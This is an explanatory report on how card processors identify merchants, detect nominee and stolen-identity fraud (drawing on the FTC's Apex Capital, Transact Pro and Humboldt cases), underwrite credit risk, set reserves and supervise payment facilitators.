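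Matching the owners against outside data improves on the US process because Stripe can notice an owner whom the applicant left out. The attestation is a much weaker check because Stripe lets the account representative sign it, though the signer must have a documented relationship with the company. If a company has poor records, the list of owners may therefore still depend on what the person who opened the account says.

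Verifying that someone owns a company is also different from verifying that person's identity. If the provider's data list Marie Dupont as the owner of a Spanish company, the match shows that the application names the recorded owner, but not that Marie knows about the Stripe account. Stripe's technical guide says that Stripe verifies owners' identities only for accounts that its risk model rates as high risk. Its help page for merchants says in one place that representatives, owners and directors all need the enhanced identity check, and in another that owners need one only occasionally. The technical guide is probably more accurate, since developers have to build their software around it.

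me&u's *Verifying your business details with Stripe UK*, written for venues that take orders through the me&u platform, set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for verifying all active directors and owners. Venues that missed it could keep trading, but Stripe would suspend their payouts. The suspension gives merchants a strong reason to respond without affecting their customers.

### How other processors divide the roles

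Other processors ask about much the same people but define their roles differently. Checkout.com's *Required verification information for US businesses* requires an authorised signatory, described as the key decision-maker for the business, whereas Stripe's representative only has to be responsible for the account. A junior employee could therefore fit Stripe's definition in the US but not Checkout.com's.

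Checkout.com's list also includes proof of identification for the beneficial owner. In the US, Stripe can wait until an account has processed $500,000 before asking its owners for any part of a Social Security number. Checkout.com asks for the merchant's annual volume, average sale and largest transaction, which suggests a slower application process suited to larger merchants.

Adyen separates the roles most explicitly. Its documentation for platforms distinguishes between owners through shareholding, owners through control, directors and signatories, and one person can hold several of these roles. For trusts, it adds roles such as trustee, settlor (whoever put the property into the trust) and beneficiary. Separating the roles makes it easier to record who has authority and who only owns shares, but the processor still needs evidence that each role is recorded correctly.

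### Checks after the account is open

Identification continues after approval, usually because the merchant reaches a threshold, the rules change, or the merchant reports something new.

In the US, Stripe verifies the tax number of a merchant that signed up through a platform once the merchant has taken 600 dollars or within 30 days of its first charge, whichever comes first. It asks for the owners' tax numbers once the merchant has taken 500,000 dollars. A small merchant may therefore never reach the checks on its owners, and a merchant that plans to disappear quickly can do so before they happen. If a merchant does not provide the required information, Stripe can pause its charges or payouts.

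A merchant must also report changes. Stripe's financial services terms of September 2026 require a merchant to update its account promptly when its representatives, beneficial owners or principals change, and to tell Stripe if it expects a change of control. If Erin buys 30 percent of the lamp shop, the shop has to add her as an owner, and the acquirer has to repeat its Mastercard screening.

A buyer can take over a merchant's Stripe agreement after a merger or a sale of substantially all the merchant's assets or shares. The merchant must promptly notify Stripe in writing, and the buyer must accept the merchant's obligations in writing and provide any documents Stripe requires.

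Replacing the representative can involve a second person too. Loke's *How do I change Ownership of my Stripe Account*, an undated guide for merchants that use Stripe through Loke, describes a letter signed by someone other than the new representative, followed by a verification call with the new representative. If Stripe still follows this procedure, it checks the representative's authority more carefully when a US company changes its representative than when the company names its first one.

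These rules mostly depend on the merchant to report the change. If Ana gives her login to a stranger without telling Stripe, the company's name, tax number and bank account stay the same, as does her verified identity. Stripe's terms forbid her to transfer the account this way, but they also let Stripe rely on any instruction given from inside the account. To notice the change, Stripe would need another signal, such as a different pattern of sales or logins, or a new bank account.

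## Accounts opened with stolen, invented or borrowed identities

People who open merchant accounts under false identities mostly use one of three kinds. A stolen identity belongs to a real person who doesn't know about the account. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a genuine Social Security number and a made-up name, to create a person who does not exist. A borrowed identity belongs to a real person, called a nominee, who agrees to lend their name to a company or account that someone else controls.

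The table shows which of the four facts of identification each one falsifies.

| | The company exists | The named person exists | The applicant is that person | That person may act for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen identity | Usually true | True | False | Sometimes true |
| Synthetic identity | Usually true | False | False | False |
| Nominee | True | True | Usually true | True on paper |

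The company in the application usually exists, since registering one is cheap. A thief with Ana's details could register a new company in her name, or apply on behalf of the lamp shop she manages. Either way, her details match the records, but the applicant isn't Ana. Stripe may never check this for a US application, since it can accept typed details without a selfie.

A synthetic identity can pass a database check even though the person doesn't exist, because some databases contain invented details that fraudsters used in earlier applications elsewhere.

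A nominee is much harder to catch. She can show her own passport and face, and if she is the company's director, she can sign on its behalf. The false statement is about who owns and controls the company, and US banks are usually allowed to take the customer's word for that.

Thieves can also steal a company's identity. The news site ExecutiveGov describes an older case in which fake merchants used real companies' tax numbers and gave virtual office addresses near the real businesses.

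### The Apex Capital case

Phillip Peikos and David Barnett ran Apex Capital Group, a Wyoming company, from California. They sold diet pills, skin creams and similar products online. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued them in November 2018 and described the scheme in its *First Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2019). All the defendants settled, so no court tried the facts, but the FTC quoted their emails and reproduced two of the checks they submitted.

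Apex offered "free" trials for a shipping fee of about 5 dollars. Two weeks later it charged the customer about 90 dollars, and usually another 90 every month until the customer managed to cancel. Many customers disputed the charges. A merchant with that many disputes would soon lose an account in its own name, so Apex used accounts in other names.

The FTC alleged that Peikos and Barnett formed at least 32 companies in Wyoming, or had others form them. None had employees or did any business. At least 13 Californians, some of them relatives or neighbours of an Apex employee, acted as nominees and were listed as the companies' principal owners on applications for merchant accounts. Each received about 1,000 dollars a month and did nothing else for the companies. Paying all 13 at once would have cost Apex about 13,000 dollars a month, which it could recover from 145 customers at 90 dollars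 each.

At least ten applications included a copy of a check from the shell company's bank account, altered to show the nominee's name. None of the nominees could sign for these accounts. Two applications had checks with the same account number and check number but different nominees' names, and Peikos was a signatory on that account. Anyone who saw both copies could have spotted the forgery, but Apex applied through several sales firms, so perhaps nobody saw both.

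Apex obtained more than 40 US merchant accounts with these applications. Nearly all were later closed, many because of excessive disputes. Monitoring therefore led to individual accounts being closed, but the business continued through the others.

From July 2014 the two men also set up at least 37 UK companies, often with the same Californians as directors. The real owners of these companies were easier to find. One of the companies, Omni Group Limited, owned or controlled at least 20 of the others, and its original shareholders were Peikos and Barnett. The Wyoming companies probably left no similar trail in public records.

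### The processor's part

According to the FTC, the UK companies' processor, SIA Transact Pro, knew who was behind them. Transact Pro, a Latvian electronic money institution, approved and helped open more than 50 merchant accounts for Apex at two Latvian banks between 2015 and 2018. The applications named the nominee directors, but Transact Pro dealt with Peikos, Barnett and Apex's employees, who submitted applications for several shell companies at a time. It also sent them reports that combined the shells' transactions.

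Transact Pro processed about 17.78 million pounds and 18 million dollars through these accounts. Its fees were about 3.4 million pounds and 2.1 million dollars, or 19 percent of the sales in pounds and 12 percent of those in dollars. In the lamp example, the acquirer and processor together kept 1 percent. The fees included a flat charge for each dispute, so Transact Pro made money from disputes, which should have been a warning sign.

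The FTC also alleged that Transact Pro helped hide those disputes. It spread Apex's sales over many small accounts to keep the number of disputes in each below the card networks' limits, a practice called load balancing. It also ran, or let Apex run, many thousands of tiny payments that were not real sales. These payments lowered the ratio of disputes to sales.

A court halted the scheme in November 2018. The FTC announced judgments of $60.3 million against Peikos and the companies and $47.3 million against Barnett, but the orders suspended part of each judgment once the defendants gave up specified assets. The agency expected to recover between $3 million and just over $6 million.

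Transact Pro and its former chief executive, Mark Moskvins, settled for 3.5 million dollars, according to the FTC. Transact Pro's fees had been worth more than 6 million dollars at the exchange rates of the time. The settlement also banned them from processing for certain kinds of merchant and required them to screen high-risk clients more closely. In September 2024 the FTC returned more than 2.8 million dollars to customers, who had lost tens of millions.

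### The bank accounts behind the shell companies

Apex's shell companies had bank accounts in their own names at Wells Fargo. Such accounts are useful evidence only if the bank has checked its customers properly. The courts appointed Thomas McNamara as receiver to take charge of Apex and a similar scheme called Triangle, and he later sued the bank.

*Receiver's Complaint* (McNamara, 2021) alleges that Wells Fargo opened more than 150 accounts for about 100 shell companies, as many as six in a day. It also alleges that the bankers knew the named owners did not control the accounts but opened them anyway, encouraged by sales targets.

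US banks did not have to identify companies' beneficial owners until May 2018, so Wells Fargo probably opened most of these accounts under looser rules. The current rule might not have helped much, because a banker willing to ignore reasons for doubt can still take the customer's word about ownership.

As part of the Triangle scheme, the company's owner used a man and his mother as the named owners of two shell companies. The son was a nominee, but his mother did not know about the arrangement, which made her closer to a victim of identity theft. The son worried that the bank might call her. Triangle's owner told him it would not, and McNamara alleged that it never did. A single call could have revealed that she did not know.

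Wells Fargo agreed to pay $33 million to settle McNamara's suit and a class action by customers. A court preliminarily approved the settlement in November 2025, according to *Wells Fargo Knowingly Aided ‘Risk-Free’ Trial Scams, Class Action Lawsuit Alleges*.

### Later cases

Shell companies with borrowed names have remained in use since Apex. In September 2026 Humboldt Merchant Services, a US firm that signs up high-risk merchants for an acquirer, agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle an FTC lawsuit. According to Payments Dive, the FTC alleged that Humboldt processed about 100 million dollars through more than 1,000 sham merchant accounts between 2021 and 2023. The average was about 100,000 dollars per account, which could pass for a small shop's sales. Humboldt admitted no wrongdoing and said the events occurred under its former leadership.

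One of the businesses behind those accounts was Legion Media, which the FTC (2024) had already accused of managing more than 100 merchant accounts through shell companies and straw owners. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise* (2026) describes FTC allegations against Genesis Tech and its subsidiaries. Affiliates incorporated in Cyprus and operating in Ukraine allegedly used Delaware companies to access US payment processing. The FTC says the group kept registering new companies and opening new merchant accounts to hide its identity.

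### AI-made documents and faces

Generative AI has made it easier to produce convincing documents for a stolen or synthetic identity. In November 2024 FinCEN warned US financial institutions about deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio or video made to seem real. The institutions had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often altered or invented identity documents. FinCEN said criminals had used deepfakes to open accounts, which then received money from other frauds.

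The alert listed warning signs for institutions, such as identity documents that don't fit the rest of a customer's profile, a photo that matches an online gallery of AI-made faces, or a customer who cites technical trouble to avoid a live check. It covered accounts at financial institutions in general and did not estimate how many merchant applications were false.

More recent figures don't fill that gap. Mastercard's *Building digital trust by combating scams and fraudulent merchants* (2025) describes how criminals use stolen and synthetic identities to get fraudulent merchants past security checks, and says the number of new businesses each month helps some of these merchants avoid detection. But the increases it reports for 2024, 56 percent in scam-related fraud and 121 percent in the losses, are for scams in general. The 442 billion dollars that Hyman cites is likewise an estimate of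 consumers' worldwide losses to online scams.

A processor cannot work out from these figures how many of its applicants are fake, because one false merchant can cheat thousands of customers and a scam can also use a correctly identified company. The most reliable numbers for merchant accounts are still the counts in court cases, such as the 1,000 at Humboldt. The FTC's allegations in those cases concern shell companies and straw owners, not deepfakes. But the Humboldt accounts date from 2021 to 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that they are a poor guide to the applications processors receive now.

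Processors have responded partly with liveness checks and partly by relying less on the application. Mastercard now offers acquirers a service that combines identity data with a merchant's behaviour on and off its network, and offers issuers a related risk indicator. In a pilot with one issuer, according to Hyman, the indicator detected about 80 percent of the merchants that the issuer had identified as risky. It flagged many of them well before the issuer did, some up to 90 days earlier. The results are promising but hard to judge without knowing how many honest merchants the indicator also flagged. They also cover risky merchants of every kind, so they don't show how well the indicator detects false identities.

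Better face checks should make stolen and synthetic identities harder to use, but they do little about nominees, who show their own faces. A scheme the size of Apex can afford to pay a nominee 1,000 dollars a month, so stricter checks may push organised fraudsters towards paying real people.

### Signals that link accounts

A nominee may look normal in a single application. Signs of a nominee often appear only when a processor compares supposedly unrelated merchants. The table gives examples from the Apex case, with innocent explanations that a processor would have to rule out.

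| Signal | In the Apex case | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared address | Dozens of UK companies gave the same house in Bedford, the same virtual office in London, or both | One agent registers many companies |
| Shared bank account | Transact Pro offered to pay several shells' sales into one Omni account | A parent company collects its subsidiaries' income |
| Reused document | Two applications had the same check with different names | Almost none |
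| Shared contact | Apex's staff dealt with the processor for all the shells | A bookkeeper works for several clients |
| Many tiny payments | Apex and Transact Pro ran them to lower dispute ratios | The merchant sells cheap downloads |

Processors can also compare the devices and internet addresses that merchants use to log in. A shared laptop may have an innocent explanation, such as a married couple who each run a shop, but it is much harder to explain when thirteen supposedly unrelated companies use it.

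A sudden rise in sales is weaker evidence, because honest shops have them too, but it matters more when combined with other changes. Mastercard describes criminals who break into a reputable merchant's account and quickly change its bank details, so a new payout account followed by a jump in sales deserves a prompt call to the owner. All four facts may have been true when that merchant applied.

No single institution sees the whole pattern. Apex's US processors paid each shell company's sales into that company's own account, and the money then moved to a single Apex account at Citibank. The processors could not see that last transfer, although the banks could.

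The FTC alleged that Humboldt opened sham accounts despite warning signs, and that such accounts typically had dispute rates almost ten times what the card networks consider excessive. According to San Bernardino American News' *FTC Takes Action Against Payment Processor Humboldt Merchant Services* (2026), the settlement bans Humboldt from processing payments for straw companies and for certain online merchants, including new ones, whose only business location is a rented mailbox.

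### The person whose name was used

A victim of identity theft never agreed to the processor's terms, so she should not be liable to the processor when customers dispute the sales. But she may first learn about the account from a debt collector or a tax form. US processors report merchants' card sales to the IRS under the taxpayer number on the account, so the IRS may ask her about income that someone else received. She may also appear on MATCH as the owner of a terminated business, although the database has a reason code for identity theft.

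To clear her name, she has to show that someone else applied. The best evidence is often in the processor's records, such as the selfie, the login history and the bank account that received the money. She has none of these, so her case depends largely on how willing the processor is to check them.

Nominees are in a weaker position than people whose identities were stolen, because they agreed to take part. In the Apex case, the FTC sued the two principals, 12 companies, Transact Pro and its chief executive, but none of the nominees. Nominees in other cases could still be liable, since knowingly signing a false statement of ownership may be fraud.

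Some nominees may not understand what they are joining. In the case with the borrowed tax numbers, the scammers used spam email to recruit at least 14 people in the US. These recruits formed 16 companies, opened the bank accounts that received the card payments, and sent the money overseas. Their names were on the companies and accounts, which made them much easier to find than the scammers.

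## Judging the merchant's credit risk and setting reserves

A processor can lose money on a merchant even after correctly identifying it, because honest companies can go bankrupt. An underwriter, who may be a person or a program, estimates how much the processor would have to pay if the merchant stopped covering its disputes, and how likely that is. The processor then decides whether to accept the merchant and how much of the merchant's money to hold back.

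### What the underwriter estimates

The possible loss depends mostly on the merchant's monthly sales, how long customers wait for delivery, and how many of them dispute the charge. Underwriters use the merchant category code to make a first estimate of delivery times and dispute rates. The OCC regards airline tickets, health club memberships and travel clubs as riskier than most sales because customers pay in advance and don't start disputing charges until the delivery date.

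Billing in advance has the same effect. Suppose a software company sells $100,000 of annual subscriptions every month. A customer who paid three months ago is still owed nine months of service. On average, the company owes each customer about half a year of service, or roughly $600,000 in total.

The size of the average sale (the ticket size) affects how far the underwriter can trust a merchant's record. A shop with monthly sales of $100,000 might sell 1,000 lamps or 20 kitchens. For the kitchen seller, one disputed sale is 5 percent of the month's sales, so a few months without a dispute are weak evidence of low risk.

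A merchant's refund terms also affect its credit risk. Customers who can easily get a refund have less reason to dispute the charge with their bank, but the merchant needs cash to pay them. Stripe's *Credit Account Review Process* gives a doubling of refunds from one week or month to the next as an example of a sign that a business may be struggling to fill its orders. Stripe also treats dispute rates above 0.75 percent, long delivery times and sharp rises in sales as signs of high credit risk.

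The underwriter judges whether the merchant might fail by looking at its finances and history. PayPal considers how long the company has been in business, its record with PayPal and other processors, and the credit history of the business, its owner, or both. The owner's credit history is most useful for a small company, which may depend on the owner's savings to get through a bad month.

### The underwriting file

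Section 7.1.2 of Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires acquirers to keep records that make a good checklist for underwriting. The table shows the main records and how each can be misleading.

| Record | What the underwriter can learn | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's statement about earlier processing agreements | Which processors it has used, and why any of them closed its account | The merchant writes it |
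| Company or personal bank statements | How much cash it has, and whether its claimed sales are plausible | Someone can alter a copy |
| Credit bureau report, or other financial and background checks | Unpaid debts and late payments | A new company has little history |
| Inspection report with photographs and a stock check | Whether it has premises and goods | It covers one day, and many online sellers hold no stock |
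| Certificate of incorporation, licences and permits | Whether it may trade | A licensed company can be insolvent |
| Personal, business or financial references | How it has treated suppliers and lenders | The merchant chooses them |
| Supplier invoices | Whether it can obtain what it sells | Forgeries are easy unless someone calls the supplier |

The file also holds the signed agreement, the record of the MATCH query, and any correspondence with issuers or the police about the merchant.

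Statements from the merchant's previous processor are probably the best evidence of its real sales and disputes. Mastercard's list does not mention them, but the OCC tells banks to analyse recent monthly statements where they exist. The OCC's minimum standards also include a credit report on the owner, a financial statement or credit report on the business, trade and bank references, and an inspection or other verification of the business. But the OCC accepts that many acquirers do only a limited review of small, low-risk merchants and save the full analysis for riskier ones.

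The records are most useful when the underwriter compares them. Suppose a shop's application gives monthly sales of $100,000 and delivery within a week, but its invoices show only $5,000 of stock and its website promises delivery in eight weeks. The underwriter should ask where the goods are coming from. Stripe's *Managing credit risk for platforms and marketplaces* suggests asking larger sellers for similar information, including proof of inventory and details of their suppliers, delivery times and refund policy.

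### Calculating the exposure

The processor's exposure is the amount it could have to pay if the merchant failed today. A simple estimate is:

exposure = undelivered sales + expected disputes on delivered sales

Two hypothetical merchants each sell $100,000 a month. One makes sofas to order and delivers them after 60 days, while the other sells downloads and delivers at once. Customers of both dispute 2 percent of delivered sales and have four months from delivery to do so.

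| | Sofa maker | Download shop |
|---|---|---|
| Undelivered sales | 2 × 100,000 = 200,000 | 0 |
| Expected disputes on delivered sales | 4 × 100,000 × 2% = 8,000 | 4 × 100,000 × 2% = 8,000 |
| Exposure | 208,000 | 8,000 |

The delivery time makes the sofa maker's exposure 26 times as large, even though the two have the same sales and the same dispute rate. (Both would count as high risk at Stripe, since 2 percent is well above 0.75.)

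The 8,000 dollars is a cautious figure for an honest merchant because it assumes that none of the disputes have arrived yet. If they come in evenly over the four months, the merchant has already paid about half of them. But if the download shop had been charging stolen cards, cardholders could dispute all four months of sales, or 400,000 dollars. The processor can therefore rely on the formula only to the extent that its fraud checks catch such merchants.

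The processor also has to weigh its exposure against what it earns from the merchant. In the lamp example, the acquirer and processor kept 1 dollar of every 100. At that rate, each of these merchants brings in 12,000 dollars a year before other costs. Without a reserve, the processor would lose money on average if the sofa maker's chance of failing in a given year were above about 6 percent (12,000 ÷ 208,000). The download shop could fail after one year and still have earned the processor more than it cost.

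apaleo's *Merchant Potential Liability* describes how Adyen calculates exposure for hotels that take payments through apaleo, an Adyen partner. A prepaid booking counts as a liability until the guest arrives. Adyen estimates the next 120 days of disputes from those of the previous 120 days and updates the figure daily.

For most merchants, though, Adyen assumes a fixed delivery time. If it assumed 14 days for the sofa maker, it would miss 46 days of undelivered sales, or about 153,000 dollars. For businesses such as airlines, hotels and concert promoters, Adyen can use the actual date of each flight, stay or event. This is much more accurate, but merchants supply the date with their payment data, so a dishonest merchant could give a false one.

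### How much a rolling reserve covers

PayPal says the most common reserve is a rolling reserve, in which the processor holds a share of each day's sales for a fixed period. In PayPal's example, the processor holds 10 percent for 90 days, so it releases day 1's money on day 91, day 2's on day 92, and so on.

If a processor holds 10 percent of each merchant's sales for 180 days, each reserve grows by 10,000 dollars a month and levels off at 60,000 dollars after six months, because the processor then releases as much each day as it adds. That reserve is more than seven times the download shop's exposure but covers only 29 percent of the sofa maker's.

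The holding period suits the sofa maker, because a customer waits 60 days for the sofa and then has 120 days to dispute the charge. But the percentage is wrong, because the processor would have to hold about 35 percent of sales to cover 208,000 dollars. Holding that much could leave the sofa maker without enough money to build the sofas. For the download shop, 2 percent held for 120 days would be enough.

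Rolling reserves are weakest when a merchant is new or growing quickly. After its first two months, the sofa maker has taken 200,000 dollars for sofas it hasn't delivered, and the reserve holds only 20,000. If an established sofa maker doubled its sales, the exposure would reach 408,000 dollars two months later, but the reserve would grow only to 80,000. The share of the exposure covered by the reserve would fall from 29 to 20 percent during the expansion, when a manufacturer is also most likely to fall behind on orders.

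A merchant cannot use the money held in its reserve. If either merchant had to replace the 60,000 dollars with a loan at 12 percent interest, it would pay 7,200 dollars a year in interest, or 0.6 percent of its sales. Under Stripe's terms, the merchant has no right to any interest the reserve earns.

European merchants also lose some legal protection when their money goes into a reserve. Stripe has to safeguard other money it holds for them, which protects that money if Stripe fails, but it does not safeguard reserves. A merchant with a large reserve is therefore exposed to the risk that Stripe fails.

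Stripe also uses fixed reserves. According to Stripe's *Reserves*, the company holds a percentage of each new sale and releases all the money on one date. In its example of a 25 percent reserve, a business has 80 dollars left from a sale after platform fees, and Stripe holds 20 of them for 30 days. It holds money from a sale three days later for only 27 days. Stripe's *connected account reserves* recommends fixed reserves to platforms for temporary concerns, such as payments for an upcoming event, and limits platforms' reserves to 180 days.

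Stripe's own reserves can last longer. A few days before a reserve expires, Stripe reviews the merchant again and may reduce, extend or increase the reserve. In rare cases it keeps a reserve indefinitely. The contract also lets Stripe hold the money until it is satisfied that the risk has been dealt with, so a merchant may not get the money back on the expected date.

### Upfront reserves, capped reserves and deposits

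A rolling reserve builds up slowly, so a processor can instead ask for a lump sum before the merchant starts selling. This upfront reserve protects the processor from the first day, but an honest new company may not have the cash.

With a capped reserve, the processor withholds a share of sales until the reserve reaches a set amount. PayPal calls that amount a minimum reserve because the merchant must then keep at least that much in its account. At 10 percent of sales, the download shop would reach a cap of 8,000 dollars in 24 days. The sofa maker would need almost 21 months to reach 208,000 dollars, so a capped reserve suits it only if the processor will bear most of the risk in the meantime.

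Adyen holds a deposit and adjusts it as the exposure changes. It first subtracts the sales money it has not yet paid out. A bank guarantee, which is a bank's promise to pay if the merchant doesn't, can replace some or all of the deposit. Adyen also accepts some risk without cover, depending on the merchant's finances and volume. With invented figures for the sofa maker, the calculation might be:

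| | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 208,000 |
| Sales not yet paid out (three days) | −10,000 |
| Bank guarantee | −100,000 |
| Risk that Adyen accepts | −50,000 |
| Required deposit | 48,000 |

If the deposit is too small, Adyen takes the difference from the merchant's next payouts. Collecting 48,000 dollars this way would take about two weeks of the sofa maker's sales. Under Adyen's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a merchant that doesn't increase its deposit on time is in breach of contract. A merchant can therefore end up in breach after a good month, because higher sales raise the processor's exposure and can lead it to require a larger deposit.

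### Delayed payouts and volume caps

A processor can also delay paying the merchant. If it waited 60 days to pay the sofa maker, it would hold about $200,000, nearly the whole exposure. The sofa maker would have to pay for wood and wages without its customers' money.

For the download shop, a three-day payout delay would hold 10,000 dollars, which is more than its exposure. Adyen uses a payout delay instead of a deposit for merchants with low volumes in low-risk industries. The delay only works if the processor notices trouble quickly. Otherwise, it will pay out the last of the money three days after sales stop, before most of the disputes arrive.

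PayPal can hold individual payments it considers risky, generally for up to 21 days. It often holds payments to new sellers and to sellers of electronics or tickets. It may release the money early if the seller uploads shipment tracking, which makes sense because delivery removes most of the risk.

A volume cap limits how much the merchant can sell in a month. Suppose the processor is willing to risk 60,000 dollars on the sofa maker. Each dollar of monthly sales creates 2.08 dollars of exposure, so without a reserve the cap would be about 28,800 dollars a month. Once the 10 percent reserve reaches its full size, each dollar of monthly sales creates only 1.48 dollars of uncovered exposure, so the cap could rise to about 40,500 dollars.

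A cap on card sales ties up none of the merchant's money, but a merchant that reaches it has to turn customers away, probably in its best month. Caps are most useful for new merchants with no sales record, and the processor can raise them as the merchants deliver what they have sold.

Mastercard's rules recommend that acquirers set alerts for new merchants whose sales differ a lot from the turnover in their business plans, but don't require a sales cap. For established merchants, acquirers must compare each day's sales with an average over at least 90 days. An alert restricts a growing business less than a cap does, but someone has to act on it before the merchant receives the payout.

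### Guarantees

A personal guarantee is a promise by an owner or another individual to pay a company's debts if the company can't. Without one, a limited company's owners normally don't owe its debts. Stripe may ask a merchant for a personal guarantee, a guarantee from its parent company or bank, or a letter of credit, another form of bank promise. Stripe has to tell the merchant the amount and the reasons, and can suspend or close the account if the merchant can't provide what it asked for.

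A personal guarantee costs the merchant nothing while the business is healthy, which makes it attractive to a young company that needs its cash. But the owner could lose their savings or home. Processors have the most reason to ask for a guarantee when the company has few assets but its owner has some.

A guarantee is worth only what the processor can collect. If the sofa maker's owner guarantees 208,000 dollars but has only 50,000 that creditors could seize, the processor can recover at most 50,000, minus its legal costs. The OCC notes that larger processors employ collectors who pursue a business's owners through negotiation or the courts. A guarantee from a nominee like those in the Apex case would probably be worth very little.

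A bank guarantee is much easier to collect on, but the bank charges a fee and usually wants collateral. A processor can also buy insurance against dispute losses that it cannot recover from merchants. According to the OCC, such policies can cover false statements on a merchant's application, but the insurer pays only if the acquiring bank has followed strict guidelines.

| Tool | Cost to the merchant | Most useful when | What the merchant needs |
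|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling reserve | A share of its sales, for months | Disputes arrive steadily after delivery | Money from future sales |
| Fixed reserve | A share of its sales, until one date | The risk ends on a known date | Money from future sales |
| Upfront reserve or deposit | Cash before or soon after it starts selling | The exposure is large from the start | Money now |
| Capped reserve | A share of its sales, up to a limit | The exposure is stable | Money from future sales |
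| Delayed payouts | Slower access to all its sales | The merchant is small, or delivers quickly | Enough cash to wait |
| Volume cap | Lost sales | The merchant has no record yet | Nothing |
| Bank guarantee | Fees, and usually collateral | A large merchant wants to keep its cash free | A willing bank |
| Personal guarantee | The owner's assets are at risk | The company has little money but its owner has some | A person with assets |

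Only the personal guarantee requires a person with assets. A parent company's guarantee relies on the parent's assets, and a business with enough cash can provide any of the other protections, whoever owns it. Cash is also better security than a personal guarantee because the processor already holds it and doesn't have to sue to collect. A processor concerned only with credit risk would therefore usually prefer a well-funded reserve to a guarantee from an owner it can reach.

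### Disputes over withheld money

Merchants' contracts give processors a lot of freedom to hold money. Stripe can set up a reserve or delay payouts if it "reasonably determines" that one of a long list of events has happened or is likely. The list includes excessive disputes, worsening finances, a change of control, and a material change in delivery times. It also includes selling, without Stripe's prior consent, goods that the merchant can't deliver immediately, so a sofa maker that builds to order should ask for consent before taking its first order. PayPal's agreement goes further and leaves decisions about reserves and holds to PayPal's "sole discretion".

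When Stripe (2026) decides under its Unacceptable Risk Policy that it can no longer serve a merchant, it typically pauses payouts for 120 days. It then reviews the account and can release the balance, keep holding it, or cancel the payout. The merchant can appeal in some cases. PayPal can hold a balance for up to 180 days if it reasonably needs protection against liability or if the merchant has broken its acceptable use policy. A 120-day pause would cover the download shop's last disputes, but the sofa maker's customers could still be disputing undelivered orders two months after the pause ended.

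In *Zepeda v. PayPal*, a class action filed in California in 2010, account holders challenged how PayPal placed holds and reserves on their money, among other practices. PayPal settled for $3.2 million, and a federal court approved the settlement in 2017. That was a small sum for a class that covered years of US account holders, and it came too late to help a business that had needed the money to pay its suppliers.

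Withholding more of a merchant's money can also cause the failure the processor fears. Frontier Airlines filed for bankruptcy in April 2008 after its card processor, First Data, said it would start withholding much more of the airline's ticket sales. First Data had good reason to worry because passengers had paid for flights that Frontier might never operate, but Frontier needed that money to keep flying. It kept operating in bankruptcy, and Republic Airways bought it in 2009.

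### Automated risk scores

A large processor has too many merchants for people to review them all, so software does much of the reviewing. Stripe combines machine-learning models, simpler rules and human reviews to find unacceptable risks. It uses internal criteria to send some applications to a human underwriter. Its automated systems monitor every account continuously, and the warning signs they find determine how often Stripe reviews a merchant. A merchant can link its bank account so that Stripe can see its current cash, which may mean fewer reviews and requests for documents.

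Automated scoring dates back to at least 2014, when the OCC described scorecards for predicting how prospective merchants would perform and neural networks that compared each sale with the merchant's earlier pattern of sales. If a bank's scorecard uses statistical methods to produce a numerical estimate, the OCC treats it as a model, which the bank has to validate and oversee.

Neither Stripe's policy nor PayPal's user agreement gives error rates for the company's models. The pilot result for Mastercard's risk indicator can't substitute for those rates, because the indicator is meant to detect scams rather than honest companies that might run out of money.

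Even a good risk score produces many false alarms, because few merchants fail. Suppose 100 of a processor's 10,000 merchants will fail this year and leave unpaid disputes. A score that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag 80 failing merchants and 495 sound ones, so about 86 percent of the flagged merchants would be sound. Closing all 575 accounts would be a costly mistake, but a modest reserve or a request for bank statements might be reasonable.

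Merchants have trouble contesting these decisions because they can't see how the processor made them. PayPal may base holds and reserves on confidential criteria and accepts no obligation to disclose them. Secrecy makes it harder for fraudsters to work around a model, but a sound merchant may not know which document would change the decision. Stripe's appeals at least include a manual review, in which the merchant can supply information the model didn't have, such as proof of delivery.

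Models are also poor at predicting events that are missing from their data. A travel agency with healthy accounts and few disputes would probably have scored well in January 2020, two months before its customers all asked for refunds. Adyen gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of why it holds deposits. A deposit based on undelivered bookings would have covered those refunds even if no model had predicted the pandemic.

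## Instant approval by payment facilitators

A merchant can open an account with a payment facilitator and take its first card payment within minutes because the facilitator already has an agreement with an acquirer and an identification number from each network. A merchant that goes directly to an acquirer needs its own agreement, which under Mastercard's rules cannot take effect until the acquirer signs it. When a merchant accepts a facilitator's terms online, the facilitator signs on the acquirer's behalf, gives the merchant its own identification number and can start submitting the merchant's sales.

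Software can match the details a merchant enters, screen names against sanctions lists and query MATCH in seconds. Reading bank statements or calling suppliers takes days, so the facilitator often leaves that work until the merchant has made some sales, a practice called deferred underwriting.

The networks accepted this model because it brought in sellers that acquirers considered too small to be worth signing. Visa (2020) gives charities, community events and farmers' markets as examples, and says the model lowers the acquirer's cost of signing and supporting small merchants. Digital Transactions reported in about 2014 that small merchants could start taking cards sooner this way than through standard underwriting.

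### What the acquirer must supervise

The acquirer remains responsible for the facilitator and its merchants, but it can delegate much of the work. Mastercard's June 2026 rulebook lets the facilitator verify that a merchant is a genuine business, keep the records, pay the merchant and monitor its sales. According to *From GARS to VARS*, an article by the consultancy RPY, the Visa Acceptance Risk Standards focus on the acquirer's own duties, whereas the older standards often listed the facilitator's duties as well.

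Visa's *Beyond the Acquirer* (2024) counts a company as a facilitator if it either signs merchants for an acquirer or receives their settlement money, so a company that does only one of these is still subject to these rules.

The acquirer must register each facilitator with the networks. Mastercard requires a separate registration for every acquirer the facilitator works with, and the acquirer must wait for written confirmation before using the facilitator. The acquirer must also confirm every calendar year that it understands and meets its own responsibilities. Visa's 2024 rules require the acquirer to attest that it has done due diligence on the facilitator, and Visa must confirm the registration before the first sale. Visa also used to certify facilitators itself in Central Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but it ended that programme on 13 August 2026 and now relies on the acquirer's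 registration there too.

Neither network lets one facilitator sign up another. This keeps a single company between the acquirer and the merchant, so the acquirer knows whom to ask about a suspicious sale. Both networks also require authorization requests to include identification numbers for the facilitator and the merchant, so an acquirer can follow the sales of a merchant it has never dealt with.

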